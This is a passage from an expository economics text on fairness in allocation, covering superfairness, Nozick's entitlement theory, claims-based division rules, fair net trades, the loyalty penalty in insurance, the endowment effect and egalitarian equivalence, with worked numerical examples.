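Sah also finds that the rich do best without intervention. Hana does not, since she gains $40 in the free market but $60 with saleable coupons. If she also owned the petrol, though, she would be $20 better off in the free market, where she could keep all 40 litres without paying Ivo for coupons. Fairness to the sellers matters too, because the cap cuts their revenue from $80 to $40. Porter criticizes Baumol for leaving out the producers and the speculators who may have stored the good in case of a shortage.

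### Tests with similar names

Several other tests have names that are easy to confuse with superfairness. Some compare a person's bundle with an average of several bundles. For example, the average of a bundle of 18 apples and a bundle of 18 loaves is 9 apples and 9 loaves.

The mildest is average no-envy, which Thomson traces to his own work and to Baumol's 1982 article. Each person must find their own bundle at least as good as the average of what the others receive. To check this, people need to know only the total stock and their own share. But an allocation can pass this test even when one person envies another. When Ann has 9 apples, Ben 27 loaves and Cal 18 apples, Ann envies Cal but does not prefer the average of the other two bundles to her own, because it also contains 9 apples.

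Zhou's strict fairness rules out envy of the average bundle of any group of other people, including a group of one. Despite the name, it allows a person to like that average exactly as much as their own bundle.

Serge Kolm's super-equity goes further than no-envy by requiring that nobody prefer any average of the bundles, even a weighted one that includes their own. The equal-income market result passes because all the bundles cost the same, so any average of them does too, and anyone could have bought it. Fay and Gus's lopsided division fails because the average of their bundles, 5 apples and 5 loaves, makes five meals, while each of them has only 3.4. Superfairness and super-equity are independent, since each of these two divisions passes one test and fails the other.

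In 1996 the mathematician Julius Barbanel introduced two tests for sharing a cake among people who value its parts differently. His "strong envy-freeness" is superfairness applied to cake. His "super envy-freeness" is stricter and requires each of *n* people to value their own piece at more than 1/*n* of the cake and every other piece at less than 1/*n*. Kolm had already used the term "super envy-free" for his own family of tests.

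| Test | What each person must think of their own bundle |
|---|---|
| No-envy | At least as good as every other person's |
| Superfairness, or strong envy-freeness | Better than every other person's |
| Average no-envy | At least as good as the average of all the others' |
| Strict fairness (Zhou) | At least as good as the average of any group of others' |
| Super-equity (Kolm) | At least as good as any average, including averages that count their own |
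| Super envy-freeness (Barbanel) | Worth more than an equal share of the total, while every other bundle is worth less |

Barbanel proved that a strongly envy-free division of a cake exists exactly when no two people value it in the same way. A super envy-free division also requires that nobody's valuation be a weighted combination of the others'. Ann, Ben and Cal don't meet this condition because Cal's value for any bundle, measured as a fraction of the whole stock, is a quarter of Ann's value plus three quarters of Ben's. If Ann and Ben both value Cal's bundle at less than a third, Cal must as well, so no way of sharing the food is super envy-free.

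With additive utilities, comparing averages adds nothing to no-envy, because a person's value for an average bundle is the average of their values for the separate bundles. If none of the separate bundles is better than their own, the average cannot be either. The comparison can matter a great deal when people like mixtures. *Strictly fair allocations in large exchange economies* (Zhou 1992) proves that when there are many people and their utility functions are differentiable, the strictly fair allocations are exactly the equal-income market ones. The theorem must rest on further assumptions, because an economy with many copies of Ann, Ben and Cal has additive utilities and would still have a wide range of strictly fair allocations.

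Varian reached a similar conclusion in 1976 by assuming instead that in a large population each person has neighbours with almost the same tastes. Bara explains that a person with a slightly higher income than a neighbour would then probably buy a bundle that the neighbour would envy. Under this assumption, efficiency and no-envy are compatible only if everyone has the same income. Ann, Ben and Cal therefore have a wide choice partly because their tastes differ so much, and in a population without such large differences only the equal-income market would remain.

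## Does it matter how a division came about?

Whether a division is envy-free or superfair depends on the bundles in it, not on how people came to hold them. The economist Randall Holcombe objected to this in a 1983 comment on Baumol, which Porter's review of *Superfairness* quotes. Suppose two equally able people begin the day with equally desirable bundles. One spends it building two chairs while the other watches television. Holcombe thought it fair for the builder to keep both chairs, but he read Baumol as saying that the fair solution would give them one each.

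The example is much weaker if we count the day as part of each bundle, as contribution fairness does. The viewer has a day of television and no chairs, and the builder has a day of work and two chairs. The viewer could also have built two chairs, so he presumably prefers the day he had. He envies nobody, so there is no reason to take a chair from the builder.

Counting hours does not help when people envy the result of a gamble or an earlier choice. Porter points out that the loser at poker prefers the winner's hand, and that someone who spent freely prefers the retirement of someone who saved. The loser and the spender may both have been content with the rules when they started, so whether there is envy depends on when we ask.

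### Who cuts and who chooses

Holcombe's *Absence of envy does not imply fairness* (1997) gives an example that involves no work or risk. Caruso and Tuesday must share some bananas and coconuts, and neither deserves more than the other. Tuesday sorts the fruit into two piles and Caruso chooses one. He takes the pile he prefers, and she has good reason not to make a pile she would be unhappy to get, so neither envies the other.

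But Tuesday knows what Caruso likes. Suppose there are 12 bananas and 12 coconuts. She prefers bananas, he prefers coconuts, and each values a favourite fruit at 2 points and the other kind at 1. An equal split is then worth 18 points to each. Tuesday puts nine coconuts in one pile and everything else in the other. Caruso values both piles at 18, so he is willing to take the coconuts, which leaves her with 12 bananas and 3 coconuts, worth 27 to her. If Caruso sorts the fruit instead, he can get 27 and leave her with 18. Neither person envies the other in either case, but whoever sorts the fruit gets the whole gain. Holcombe concludes that an outcome is fair only if a fair procedure produced it.

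Berliant, Dunz and Thomson (2000), in *On the Fairness Literature*, replied that economists had known about the divider's advantage since the 1970s. They distinguished a rule from the divisions it selects. The rule "Tuesday divides and Caruso chooses" violates anonymity, because swapping the two names changes who gets 27. An economist can therefore reject this rule and still accept that each division it produces is envy-free. Berliant, Dunz and Thomson also thought Holcombe was wrong to consider only no-envy, since the literature contained several other tests, such as egalitarian equivalence and comparisons with an equal split.

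In a rejoinder with the same title as his original paper, Holcombe pointed out that his critics had not disputed the paper's claim. He had concentrated on no-envy because they themselves had called it the central concept in the field. He seems right, because to check anonymity we have to know what would have happened if the two people had exchanged roles, and the bundles alone cannot tell us that. His critics' reply shows that axioms can deal with this kind of unfairness, but only if we apply them to the procedure as well as to its result.

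### Effort, skill and unequal starting points

Holcombe also argued that people who work harder may deserve bundles that others envy. Berliant and his co-authors replied that about twenty years of research had dealt with such concerns, at least in several important cases.

One way to allow for effort is to consider what people did in the past. In *Distributive Justice and Allocation by the Market* (1987), Biswas gives the example of Robert, who earns more per hour than Mary. If they had the same opportunities, and he trained for years while she enjoyed her youth, neither envied the other when they made their choices. Biswas does not think her later envy shows that their incomes are unfair. But many people earn less because of a disability or a neglected childhood, and Biswas thinks they have a claim to the same reward for an hour's work as anyone else.

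For these cases Biswas calls an allocation just if everyone is at least as well off as they would be with equal hourly pay. Suppose Robert earns $10 an hour, Mary earns $6, and they have the same tastes. Taxes and subsidies could give them both $8 an hour. If each works five hours, Robert pays $10 and Mary receives it. The government could instead fix this $10 payment in advance and let them keep their market wages. Robert could still work five hours and take home $40, but each extra hour would earn him $10 instead of $8, so he would rather work longer. Mary could still work five hours and take home $40, but an hour off would cost her $6 instead of $8, so she would rather work less. Both would be better off than with equal pay.

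Another approach is to accept that people start with different amounts. Yamashige (1995), in *Fairness in Markets and Government Policies*, calls an allocation "weakly envy-free" if nobody envies a person who began with the same endowment or a smaller one. Competitive market allocations always meet this definition, because someone who starts with at least as much of every good can afford anything the other person buys.

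Research of this kind answers Holcombe's point about effort fairly well, as long as we can tell effort from luck. It is less successful at meeting his demand that the process be fair, because a market remains weakly envy-free even if the people with the largest endowments stole them.

### Nozick's entitlement theory

In a 1973 article and in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* a year later, the philosopher Robert Nozick argued that the justice of a distribution depends on how people came to hold what they have. In a wholly just world, he argued, a person could become entitled to something only by justly acquiring it when nobody owned it, or by receiving it through a just transfer from someone entitled to it. If every holding came about in one of these ways, the distribution is just, however unequal it may be.

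Essential Scholars' *Essential Nozick* (2023) illustrates this with a stolen car. Smith steals Brown's car and gives it to Jones. Jones is not entitled to it, although he did nothing wrong and the gift was voluntary. If Smith had owned the car, Jones would be entitled to it. Jones has the same car either way, so comparing his bundle with other people's cannot distinguish the two cases. Nozick called theories "end-state" if they depend only on who has what, and called his own theory "historical".

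His best-known argument asks readers to start from whatever distribution they think is fair. The basketball star Wilt Chamberlain then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to a home game. If a million people come, he earns $250,000. They all paid willingly, with money that was theirs under the distribution the reader chose, so it is hard to say who has a complaint.

In *Nozick's Entitlement Theory of Justice*, the economist Kenneth Arrow notes that Nozick's theory is close to ordinary welfare economics, which also describes people as first holding goods and then trading them. Under certain conditions, a government that wants a fairer result can redistribute the initial holdings and leave the trading alone. Economists treat this as a way to reach a good outcome, while Nozick thinks an outcome is just because it came about through just acquisition and voluntary transfer.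 Nozick also gives people rights to specific goods instead of to a level of satisfaction. If Ann is entitled to bread that she has no use for, taking it from her and giving it to Ben would hurt nobody, but Nozick would still consider it unjust.

Arrow concedes that people should be free to make some decisions privately, but he thinks Nozick's theory permits too much. Suppose every owner of some useful good happens to give it to the same person, who then charges very high prices. Or suppose the members of a majority each decide to trade with a minority only on terms that are bad for the minority. Every step is voluntary, so Nozick would have to call both results just. Arrow also complains that Nozick never defines a just transfer precisely. Nozick excludes fraud, for example, but it is unclear whether selling a product without mentioning that it is unsafe counts as fraud.

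Chamberlain's story troubles Arrow less. If the distribution the reader chose was already Pareto efficient, no further trade could benefit everyone involved. Arrow thinks gifts would be a stronger example, since it seems harsh to forbid people to give money to someone who already has enough.

Varian answered Nozick in 1975 with *Distributive Justice, Welfare Economics, and the Theory of Fairness*, which defended welfare economics and proposed a theory of fairness that gives more attention to whether the initial allocation is equitable. The equal-income market, in which free trade from equal shares leaves nobody envious, is one way to combine the two approaches. The trading satisfies Nozick's requirement that transfers be voluntary, but that requirement does not determine who should have owned the apples and bread at the start.

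This answer is most convincing when the goods have no history, like the apples and bread, and less convincing for the two chairs, because one person built them. Many real disputes fall between these cases, where people have done something to earn a share but their claims conflict.

### Assigning rights when claims conflict

In *Entitlement theory of justice and end-state fairness in the allocation of goods*, Ju and Moreno-Ternero (2016) model such disputes in two stages. A rule first divides the stock into individual property rights based on people's claims but not their tastes. People then trade these rights voluntarily. Finally, Ju and Moreno-Ternero check whether anyone envies anyone else.

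In Ju and Moreno-Ternero's main example, people use shared resources to produce goods together. Each person's claim is what they could have produced if they had the resources to themselves. The model also covers property disputes after an accident that was nobody's fault. In both cases, Ju and Moreno-Ternero assume that the claims are objective and that others can verify them.

They place two axioms on the first stage and one on the second:

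- **Self-ownership:** if the claims add up exactly to the stock, everyone gets exactly what they claim.
- **Solidarity:** if more people arrive, whether or not the stock changes too, the people already there do not move in opposite directions. None of them gains while another loses.
- **Voluntary exchange:** nobody ends up worse off than if they had kept their original rights.

Self-ownership and solidarity together imply that nobody gets more than their claim when there is too little to go round, and that nobody gets less than their claim when there is more than enough.

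Suppose Jana stored 36 sacks of wheat and 36 sacks of beans in a barn, and Karl stored 24 of each. A flood leaves 40 sacks of each, but Jana and Karl together claim 60. Ju and Moreno-Ternero study two rules for dividing what is left.

The first, "constrained equal awards", divides each good as equally as possible without giving anyone more than they claim. If person *i* claims cᵢ sacks, they get min{cᵢ, λ}, where λ is set so that the awards use up the stock. Jana and Karl each get 20 sacks of each good. The second, "constrained equal net-awards", divides the loss equally but leaves nobody with less than nothing. Each person gets max{cᵢ − ν, 0}, where ν is again set to use up the stock. Jana and Karl each lose ten sacks of each good, so she gets 26 and he gets 14.

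An earlier paper, *Fair allocation of disputed properties* (Ju and Moreno-Ternero, 2014), also considered the proportional rule, which gives everyone the same percentage of their claim. Jana and Karl would each get two thirds of their claim, which is 24 sacks of each good for her and 16 for him.

Each rule corresponds to its own kind of no-envy. While ordinary no-envy compares people's final bundles, "net-no-envy" compares their losses, so Jana must not prefer her claim minus Karl's loss to what she has. If person *i* ends up with the bundle zᵢ, this means that

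uᵢ(zᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(cᵢ − (cⱼ − zⱼ)) for every pair of people *i* and *j*.

"Relative no-envy" compares people by the percentage of their claims they receive. To see the differences, suppose Jana and Karl both value a sack of wheat as much as a sack of beans, so neither can gain from trade without making the other worse off.

| Rule | Jana's sacks of each good | Karl's sacks of each good | Who prefers the other's bundle? | Who prefers the other's loss? | Who prefers the other's percentage? |
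|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | 20 | 20 | Nobody | Jana | Jana |
| Constrained equal net-awards | 26 | 14 | Karl | Nobody | Karl |
| Proportional | 24 | 16 | Karl | Jana | Nobody |

### What the two stages can guarantee

In the 2016 paper, Ju and Moreno-Ternero prove that constrained equal awards followed by trade in a competitive market is efficient and leaves no envy if an equal split is compatible with everyone's claims. The reason is the same as in the equal-income market. Constrained equal net-awards followed by market trade is efficient and satisfies net-no-envy if an equal division of the loss leaves nobody with a negative amount. Everyone can make the same trades at market prices, so people who start with equal losses could each have ended up with anyone else's final loss.

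They also prove the converse, that among rules satisfying self-ownership and solidarity, only constrained equal awards guarantees no-envy after voluntary exchange, and only constrained equal net-awards guarantees net-no-envy. To prove this, they take a rule that does not divide the stock equally when it could, and find tastes that cause envy. If Jana gets 26 sacks of each good and Karl gets 14, then with the tastes in the table he values his rights at 28 and she values hers at 52. Neither will accept less, and there are only 80 sacks in all, so no voluntary exchange can change those totals, and Karl envies Jana whatever they trade.

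With other tastes, the choice of rule may not affect who ends up with what. Suppose Jana values wheat twice as much as beans, and Karl values beans twice as much as wheat. Under all three rules, trading in a competitive market then leaves Jana with all the wheat and Karl with all the beans, and neither envies the other. Only the price differs, with a sack of beans costing one sack of wheat after constrained equal awards, two thirds of a sack after the proportional rule, and about 0.54 of a sack after constrained equal net-awards. The theorem is about what a rule can guarantee before anyone knows people's tastes.

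The guarantee also has limits. If Karl had stored only 12 sacks of each good, constrained equal awards would give him 12 sacks of each and Jana 28. With the tastes in the table, he would envy Jana, and no rule that respects the claims could give him more. The 2014 paper shows that no way of assigning rights, followed by voluntary exchange, can guarantee both efficiency and relative no-envy.

Governments face a similar choice when they issue tradable permits for greenhouse gas emissions. Ju and Moreno-Ternero match equal permits per person with equal division, the "polluter pays" principle with proportional division, and equal burden sharing with equal sacrifice. Countries at different stages of development tend to support different rules, and trading the permits afterwards does not settle which rule to use.

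Ju and Moreno-Ternero conclude that Nozick's approach and end-state tests complement each other. Respect for claims alone allows almost any division of what the flood left, but the no-envy test narrows the choice to one rule. Voluntary trade, in turn, produces an efficient and envy-free result without any authority having to know what people like.

The model shows that the two approaches are compatible, but a follower of Nozick need not accept its conclusion. Jana stored 50% more than Karl, and she might ask why she should get only half of what is left. Ju and Moreno-Ternero get equal shares because they require no-envy at the end, which Nozick rejected. If they require net-no-envy instead, Jana gets 26 sacks of each good. We can choose between the two tests only if we have already decided how much her larger deposit should count.

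History also affects the result only through the claims, so someone has to correct the claims before applying any of the rules. If ten of Karl's sacks of each good had been stolen from Jana, her claim would rise to 46 and his would fall to 14. Constrained equal awards would then give her 26 sacks of each good and him 14, instead of 20 each.

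## What is a reversible transaction, and is it fair?

Once people know what belongs to them, they can trade, and the terms of a trade can also be fair or unfair. One appealing idea is that a fair transaction is a reversible one, but "reversible transaction" has no settled meaning in economics. It could mean that the buyer and the seller would be willing to trade places, that anyone who can buy at a price can also sell at it, or that the parties can cancel the deal and take back what they gave. A deal can be reversible in one of these senses but not another.

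### Trading places

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal start from the equal split, and Ann trades Ben her nine loaves for nine apples, as in the equal-income market. Ann's utility rises from 9 to 18, and Ben's rises from 27 to 36. Neither would want to switch sides in the trade. On Ben's side, Ann would have 18 loaves and no apples, which would give her a utility of 0. On Ann's side, Ben would have 18 apples and no loaves, which would give him a utility of 18.

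The same is true of every two-person trade that benefits both sides, as long as nobody dislikes mixtures. Each person's starting holdings are halfway between what they would have after the trade and what they would have after its reverse, so anyone who preferred both outcomes to the starting point would have to dislike mixtures. Two people who can each use only one good at a time are an exception, because either would be glad to end up with 18 apples or with 18 loaves.

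A milder test requires only that neither side prefer the other's position, but every trade that benefits both sides passes it. If Ben paid a single apple for all nine loaves, Ann would still rather be the seller, because as the buyer she would give up an apple and get only bread. The test therefore cannot distinguish fair prices from unfair ones.

The test is useful only if it compares terms rather than tastes. We could ask whether the price would stay the same if Ann wanted the bread and Ben had no use for it. This applies the anonymity axiom to a deal. It excludes the rule "Ann names the price" but allows "the seller names the price", which treats Ann and Ben alike but still favours the seller.

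A stricter version requires that nobody mind whether they are the buyer or the seller. Nine loaves are worth 18 apples to Ben and nothing to Ann, so the deal creates a gain worth 18 apples. If Ben gives Ann nine apples for the loaves, each of them gains nine. If he gives her five, she gains five and he gains 13, so anyone would rather be the buyer. But this version requires comparing one person's gain with another's, which is possible here only because we have agreed to count both gains in apples.

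Thomson describes a test that avoids such comparisons. We start with an efficient division, reassign its bundles among the people, and let them trade under whatever rule the group uses. The division passes if trade can lead back to it after every possible reassignment.

When the rule is market trading, the equal-income market result passes the test. Suppose Ann receives Ben's 18 loaves, Ben receives Cal's 9 apples and 9 loaves, and Cal receives Ann's 18 apples. At one apple per loaf, each of them can buy back what they had before. The superfair division that gives Ann 16 apples, Ben 17 loaves, and Cal 11 apples and 10 loaves fails the test. If Ann and Cal exchange bundles, the market price is again one apple per loaf, so Ann can trade Cal's 10 loaves for apples and end up with 21 apples instead of her original 16.

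Which divisions pass the test depends on how people may trade after the swap. Thomson proves that if they trade in a market, only equal-income market outcomes pass. If they may instead reach any efficient outcome that leaves nobody worse off than before the trade, the divisions that pass are exactly the efficient envy-free ones.

### The same terms for everyone

A currency dealer who buys and sells euros at the same rate lets customers trade in either direction on the same terms. Most shops will not buy back goods, such as bread, at the price they charge for them.

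Schmeidler and Vind (1972), in *Fair net trades*, turned this kind of openness into a test. A person's net trade is what they gain and give up, counted from their endowment. If person *i* starts with ωᵢ and makes the net trade tᵢ, the trades are envy-free when

uᵢ(ωᵢ + tᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(ωᵢ + tⱼ) for every pair of people *i* and *j*.

We leave out any comparison in which *i* would have to hand over more of a good than they own. Thomson credits Serge Kolm with the same idea in the same year. Schmeidler and Vind also defined a stronger test, under which nobody wants another person's trade or any combination of other people's trades, including repeats of the same trade. If Ann would like to make Ben's trade twice, the trades fail this stronger test.

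Trades in a competitive market pass both tests, because anyone with enough goods to hand over could have made anyone else's trade, or several such trades, at the same prices.

Free bargaining does not guarantee the same result. Hervés-Beloso and colleagues adapt an example in which three people, here called Lena, Milo and Nora, have the same tastes. Each gets a utility of √a + √b from *a* apples and *b* loaves. Lena starts with 8 loaves, and Milo and Nora start with 4 apples each.

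| Person | Gives | Receives | Ends with | Utility before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | 2.5 loaves | 5.5 apples | 5.5 apples, 5.5 loaves | 2.83, 4.69 |
| Milo | 2.5 apples | 1.5 loaves | 1.5 apples, 1.5 loaves | 2, 2.45 |
| Nora | 3 apples | 1 loaf | 1 apple, 1 loaf | 2, 2 |

No group of them could do better by trading only among themselves. But Milo and Nora started with the same goods and have the same tastes, yet Milo gives about 1.7 apples for each loaf while Nora gives 3. Nora would prefer Milo's trade to her own, so the trades are not envy-free. In a competitive market, a loaf would trade for one apple, and Milo and Nora would each end up with 2 apples and 2 loaves.

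### How open terms lead to prices

The test of fair net trades applies only to trades that people actually make, whereas Hammond (2004), in *Competitive Market Mechanisms as Social Choice Procedures*, also considers the trades they are allowed to make. People have "equal rights to trade" if everyone has the same list of permitted trades and each person makes the trade they like best among those on the list that they are able to make. Hammond then adds the rights to combine trades on the list and to scale any of them up or down.

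These rights already allow people to reverse trades. Everyone's net trades add up to zero, because whatever one person receives, someone else gives up. The reverse of one person's trade is therefore the sum of everyone else's trades, which anyone may make. In the equal-income market, for example, Cal trades nothing, so Ben's trade of nine apples for nine loaves is the exact reverse of Ann's.

Now suppose the list allowed people to trade bread in both directions at two prices, one apple per loaf and two apples per loaf. Anyone could buy a loaf for one apple, sell it for two and keep an apple for nothing. They could also do this on any scale, so nobody who likes apples would have a best trade. If no combination of trades gives something for nothing, all trades in bread and apples must have the same price. Let the price of a loaf be *p* apples, and let *a* and *b* be the apples and loaves that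 someone gains, with negative numbers for what they give up. Then every trade on the list satisfies

a + p·b = 0.

The argument works in the same way for more goods. If a loaf costs two apples and a cheese costs three loaves, then a cheese has to cost six apples, because at any other price people could profit by trading in a circle. In general, one set of positive prices values every trade on the list at zero, or

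Σ p_g · t_g = 0,

where p_g is the price of good *g* and t_g is how much of it the person gains. If the list contains no trades in cheese, its price remains open. Hammond proves that when the list contains enough independent trades to fix all the relative prices, the outcome is a competitive market equilibrium. With two goods, one trade and its reverse are enough.

Prices follow from giving everyone the same rights and letting people combine and scale their trades, so there is no need to assume them at the start.

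A list whose only item is "no trade" still satisfies the definition, because everybody has equal rights, but Ann has to keep bread she has no use for. Hammond excludes this case by also requiring efficiency. Hammond's earlier *Equal Rights to Trade and Mediate* (1999) used a right to arrange deals between other people. If Ann and Ben could not trade with each other, for example, Cal could buy Ann's nine loaves for five apples and sell them to Ben for nine apples, and all three would be better off than with the equal split.

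### Fair terms and unequal gains

A trade worth zero at market prices leaves each person's wealth unchanged. In an example from Hervés-Beloso and colleagues, scaled up here to whole numbers, Otto has 24 apples and 12 loaves, Pia has 12 of each, and each person's utility is their number of apples multiplied by their number of loaves. At the market price of 1.5 apples per loaf, Otto gives Pia three apples for two loaves. He then has 21 apples and 14 loaves, and she has 15 apples and 10 loaves. Neither would prefer the other's trade, but Pia would prefer Otto's bundle.

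Hervés-Beloso and colleagues respond with a restriction like Yamashige's, counting envy as justified only between people who started with the same endowment. Comparing trades then gives the same result as comparing bundles, because adding the same starting goods to two trades does not change which one a person prefers. The restriction makes the theory tidier, but it also means Pia has no justified complaint about the endowments themselves.

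The gains from a trade can also go entirely to one side. *Decentralized Trading Networks* (Finster, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which people make separate contracts with each other, as firms in a supply chain do. It measures gains in money, so they can be compared between people. In one example, a seller and a buyer could make either of two trades, each creating a gain of 1. We can picture a seller with two spare loaves and a buyer who has room for one. At any price above zero the seller would want to sell both, so the market price is zero and the buyer gets the whole gain. To divide the gain equally, they would have to set a price for the loaf that is sold and ignore the unsold one.

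Finster and colleagues therefore drop the market price and require only that the outcome be in the core, meaning that no group could do better by trading among its own members. Even this weaker condition leaves little room for fairness. They call a person inessential if some efficient set of trades leaves them out, and prove that an inessential person gains nothing in any core outcome. They first show that the gains in a core outcome do not depend on which efficient set of trades people carry out, because suitable prices can produce the same gains from any of them. One of those sets leaves out the inessential person, and someone who does not trade gains nothing.

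Being essential does not always help. In another example, two sellers and two buyers can together create a gain of 15, which falls if any of them leaves.

| Who leaves | What the other three can gain | The most that the person who leaves could have received |
|---|---|---|
| First seller | 12 | 3 |
| Second seller | 8 | 7 |
| First buyer | 10 | 5 |
| Second buyer | 14 | 1 |

The first seller and the first buyer can gain 8 on their own, so they must receive at least 8 between them, which means exactly 3 and 5. The second seller and the first buyer can gain 12 on their own, so the second seller must receive 7. Those three shares add up to 15, which leaves nothing for the second buyer, although the others would lose 1 without her. Finster and colleagues show that this can happen only with four or more essential people. With three or fewer, a non-empty core contains an outcome in which every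 essential person gains.

They also consider taxing everyone's gain at the same rate and sharing the revenue equally. Such a tax does not disturb a competitive equilibrium, because people still do best by making the same trades. A rate of 20% would give the second buyer 0.75. But the result is no longer in the core, since some group could do better by leaving and keeping its gains untaxed.

### Deals that people can undo

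The right to cancel a deal protects people against unpleasant surprises. A customer who can return a coat does not have to know exactly how warm it is before paying. But nobody can return a haircut or a day's work. Even when a deal can be canceled, only the people who made it have the right to cancel it.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal again start with equal shares, and Ben gives Ann five apples for her nine loaves. Ann now has 14 apples, worth 14 to her instead of 9. Ben has 4 apples and 18 loaves, worth 40 to him instead of 27, so neither would cancel the deal. But Cal values Ben's new bundle at 22 and his own at 18, so the deal has made him envy Ben.

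The trade fails the test of fair net trades, because Cal would have liked to buy nine loaves for five apples himself. If Ben pays *k* apples, his bundle is worth 27 − *k* to Cal, so Cal stops envying him only when *k* reaches 9, the price in the equal-income market.

The effect of a right to cancel depends on what people can do afterwards. If cancelling only brings back the equal split, Ann will keep the deal. If she can also sell the bread to Cal instead, he might offer her six apples, and Ben would have to offer more to keep it. Their bidding would push the price towards nine.

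But bidding doesn't always remove envy. Suppose Cal buys Ann's nine loaves for nine apples, sells five to Ben for all nine of Ben's apples, and keeps the other four.

| Person | Bundle | Utility before and after | Value of Cal's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 18 apples | 9, 18 | 9 |
| Ben | 14 loaves | 27, 28 | 35 |
| Cal | 9 apples, 13 loaves | 18, 22 | 22 |

Everyone has gained and the result is efficient, but Ben envies Cal. He would like to buy directly from Ann, but she already has nine apples for her bread, and he can offer no more than nine. No group could go back to its original shares and make all its members better off. Feldman and Kirman's 1974 finding about free bargaining applies to cases like this.

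Thomson lists several related difficulties. A series of trades can lead from equal shares to an outcome with envy, even if each trade passes the fair net trades test. In some cases with only two people, no trade that benefits both can turn an inefficient envy-free division into an efficient envy-free one.

He concludes that if we choose standards for starting points, trades and outcomes separately, we can't expect them to be consistent with each other. The equal-income market is one of the few standards that are consistent in this way. If we apply its definition to trades instead of whole bundles, we get ordinary market trading. If we then apply the swap-and-trade-again test with market trading as the rule, we get the equal-income market again.

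### Customers who do not look

Real customers may have the right to cancel and to get better terms, but use neither. In *Transactional fairness in consumer markets*, Lyons and Sugden discuss the "loyalty penalty", in which a firm attracts new customers with a low price and then raises it at each renewal. Attentive customers switch, while the others pay more every year.

The Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, commissioned a telephone survey about this practice among people with motor or home insurance. In one example, Mr Smith has been with his insurer for five years and pays £500. When Mr Jones, who has an identical house, asks the same insurer for a quote, it offers him the same policy for £300. Only 9% of respondents thought this was fair, but 80% thought it fair that a customer who shopped around could save £75 by moving to another insurer.

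Lyons and Sugden argue that standard welfare economics has trouble explaining this reaction. Their other main example is "bill shock", in which a bank or phone company charges little for its basic service but a lot for extras such as an unarranged overdraft. In a competitive market, the firms make no unusual profit, because they use income from the extras to keep the basic price low. Careless customers in effect pay part of careful customers' bills. An economist would usually judge such a transfer by asking who is richer.

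But suppose the careless customer is Arthur, an 85-year-old widower with a good pension and a failing memory, and the careful one is Bella, a single mother on a low income. The transfer goes from someone better off to someone worse off, yet many people would still say the bank had treated Arthur unfairly. Lyons and Sugden therefore propose a separate standard, "transactional fairness", which depends only on the relationship between buyer and seller. They intend it to supplement efficiency and distributional equity, and base it on people's opportunities instead of their welfare.

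The loyalty penalty also shows that open terms require more than a formal right. Mr Smith may be free to leave at each renewal, and may even be eligible for a cheaper policy from his own insurer, but the insurer makes money from him because he doesn't know this or doesn't check.

### When ownership changes what people want

All of these tests assume that people rank bundles the same way whether or not they own them. Knetsch (1989), in *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, tested this assumption with students in Canada. He gave one class coffee mugs and, after a short questionnaire, offered each student a 400-gram bar of Swiss chocolate in exchange. A second class received the chocolate first and could exchange it for a mug. A third group chose between a mug and the chocolate.

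| Group | Students | Preferred the mug | Preferred the chocolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with a mug | 76 | 89% | 11% |
| Started with chocolate | 87 | 10% | 90% |
| Started with neither | 55 | 56% | 44% |

If ownership made no difference, the three groups should have given roughly the same answers. Trading took almost no effort, since students only had to hold up a piece of paper that said "trade".

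In his second experiment, Knetsch gave 41 students two smaller chocolate bars each and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell both. He gave another 39 students two dollars each and asked for the smallest number of bars they would accept in return. A randomly drawn card then set the actual offer, so students did best by answering honestly. On average, those who owned the chocolate valued a bar at about $1.83, and those who owned the money valued it at about $0.90. Knetsch had checked beforehand that the students understood the procedure, and dropped four groups in which more than a quarter did not.

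Economists call this tendency to value things more highly after receiving them the endowment effect. In papers published in 2005 and 2007, Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler argued that such results can come from the way experimenters run the test. Participants may misunderstand how their answers set the price, or take the item they receive as a hint about which one is better. The gap between buying and selling prices for mugs disappeared when Plott and Zeiler gave participants training, paid practice and anonymity. The reluctance to swap disappeared when they changed how they handed out the goods and collected the choices. Knetsch's first experiment is open to some of these criticisms because students made their choices in front of the class. His second is less open to them because he explained the procedure repeatedly and tested whether students had understood it.

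If the effect is real, it weakens tests that ask people whether they would swap. Suppose we hand out 100 mugs and 100 chocolate bars at random to 200 people like Knetsch's students. Going by the group that started with neither, 44 of the people with mugs and 56 of those with chocolate would have chosen the other item. Once they have their items, only 11 of the people with mugs and 10 of those with chocolate want to swap. The number of envious people has fallen from 100 to 21 with the same allocation.

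Refusing to undo a deal also becomes weaker evidence that the deal was a good one. Whether Knetsch gave people a mug or chocolate, most refused to swap it for the other, so either item would count as a good deal by this test.

Open terms are less affected, because a shop can offer to buy and sell chocolate at $1.30 however much people value it. But the average owner in the second experiment would not sell at that price, and the average non-owner would not buy. Knetsch expects fewer trades than standard theory predicts, so the initial division would have more effect on who ends up with what.

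Anyone who uses a swap test therefore has to decide whether people should judge the bundles before or after they own them. Students who have not yet received anything can judge fairly neutrally, but heirs who grew up with the family silver and tenants who have lived in a house for years cannot.

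## What do the rivals of no-envy demand?

Under no-envy, people compare their own bundle with other people's, while its rivals use other comparisons. Under egalitarian equivalence, people compare their bundle with a reference bundle that nobody need receive. Other rules compare utility numbers, or compare what people gain from an agreement with what they could have gained.

### One reference bundle for everyone

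Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed egalitarian equivalence in 1978. An allocation is egalitarian-equivalent when there is one reference bundle that each person finds exactly as good as their own. If the reference bundle is *z*, this means that

uᵢ(xᵢ) = uᵢ(z) for every person *i*.

If everyone received *z*, the division would be equal. The test therefore accepts any allocation that everyone finds just as good as receiving *z*.

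Suppose *z* contains *r* apples and *r* loaves. Ann values it at *r*, Ben at 3*r* and Cal at 2*r*. To match that value efficiently, Ann needs *r* apples, Ben needs 1.5*r* loaves, and Cal needs 2*r* items of either kind. The total is 4.5*r* items, and the stock has 54, so *r* is 12. Ann gets 12 apples, Ben gets 18 loaves, and Cal gets the remaining 15 apples and 9 loaves.

The three could not all have had the reference bundle, since that would take 36 apples and 36 loaves. Some economists object to comparing a real division with an impossible one. Thomson does not find the comparison unreasonable, because researchers in bargaining theory and other fields also judge outcomes by what people would choose in hypothetical situations.

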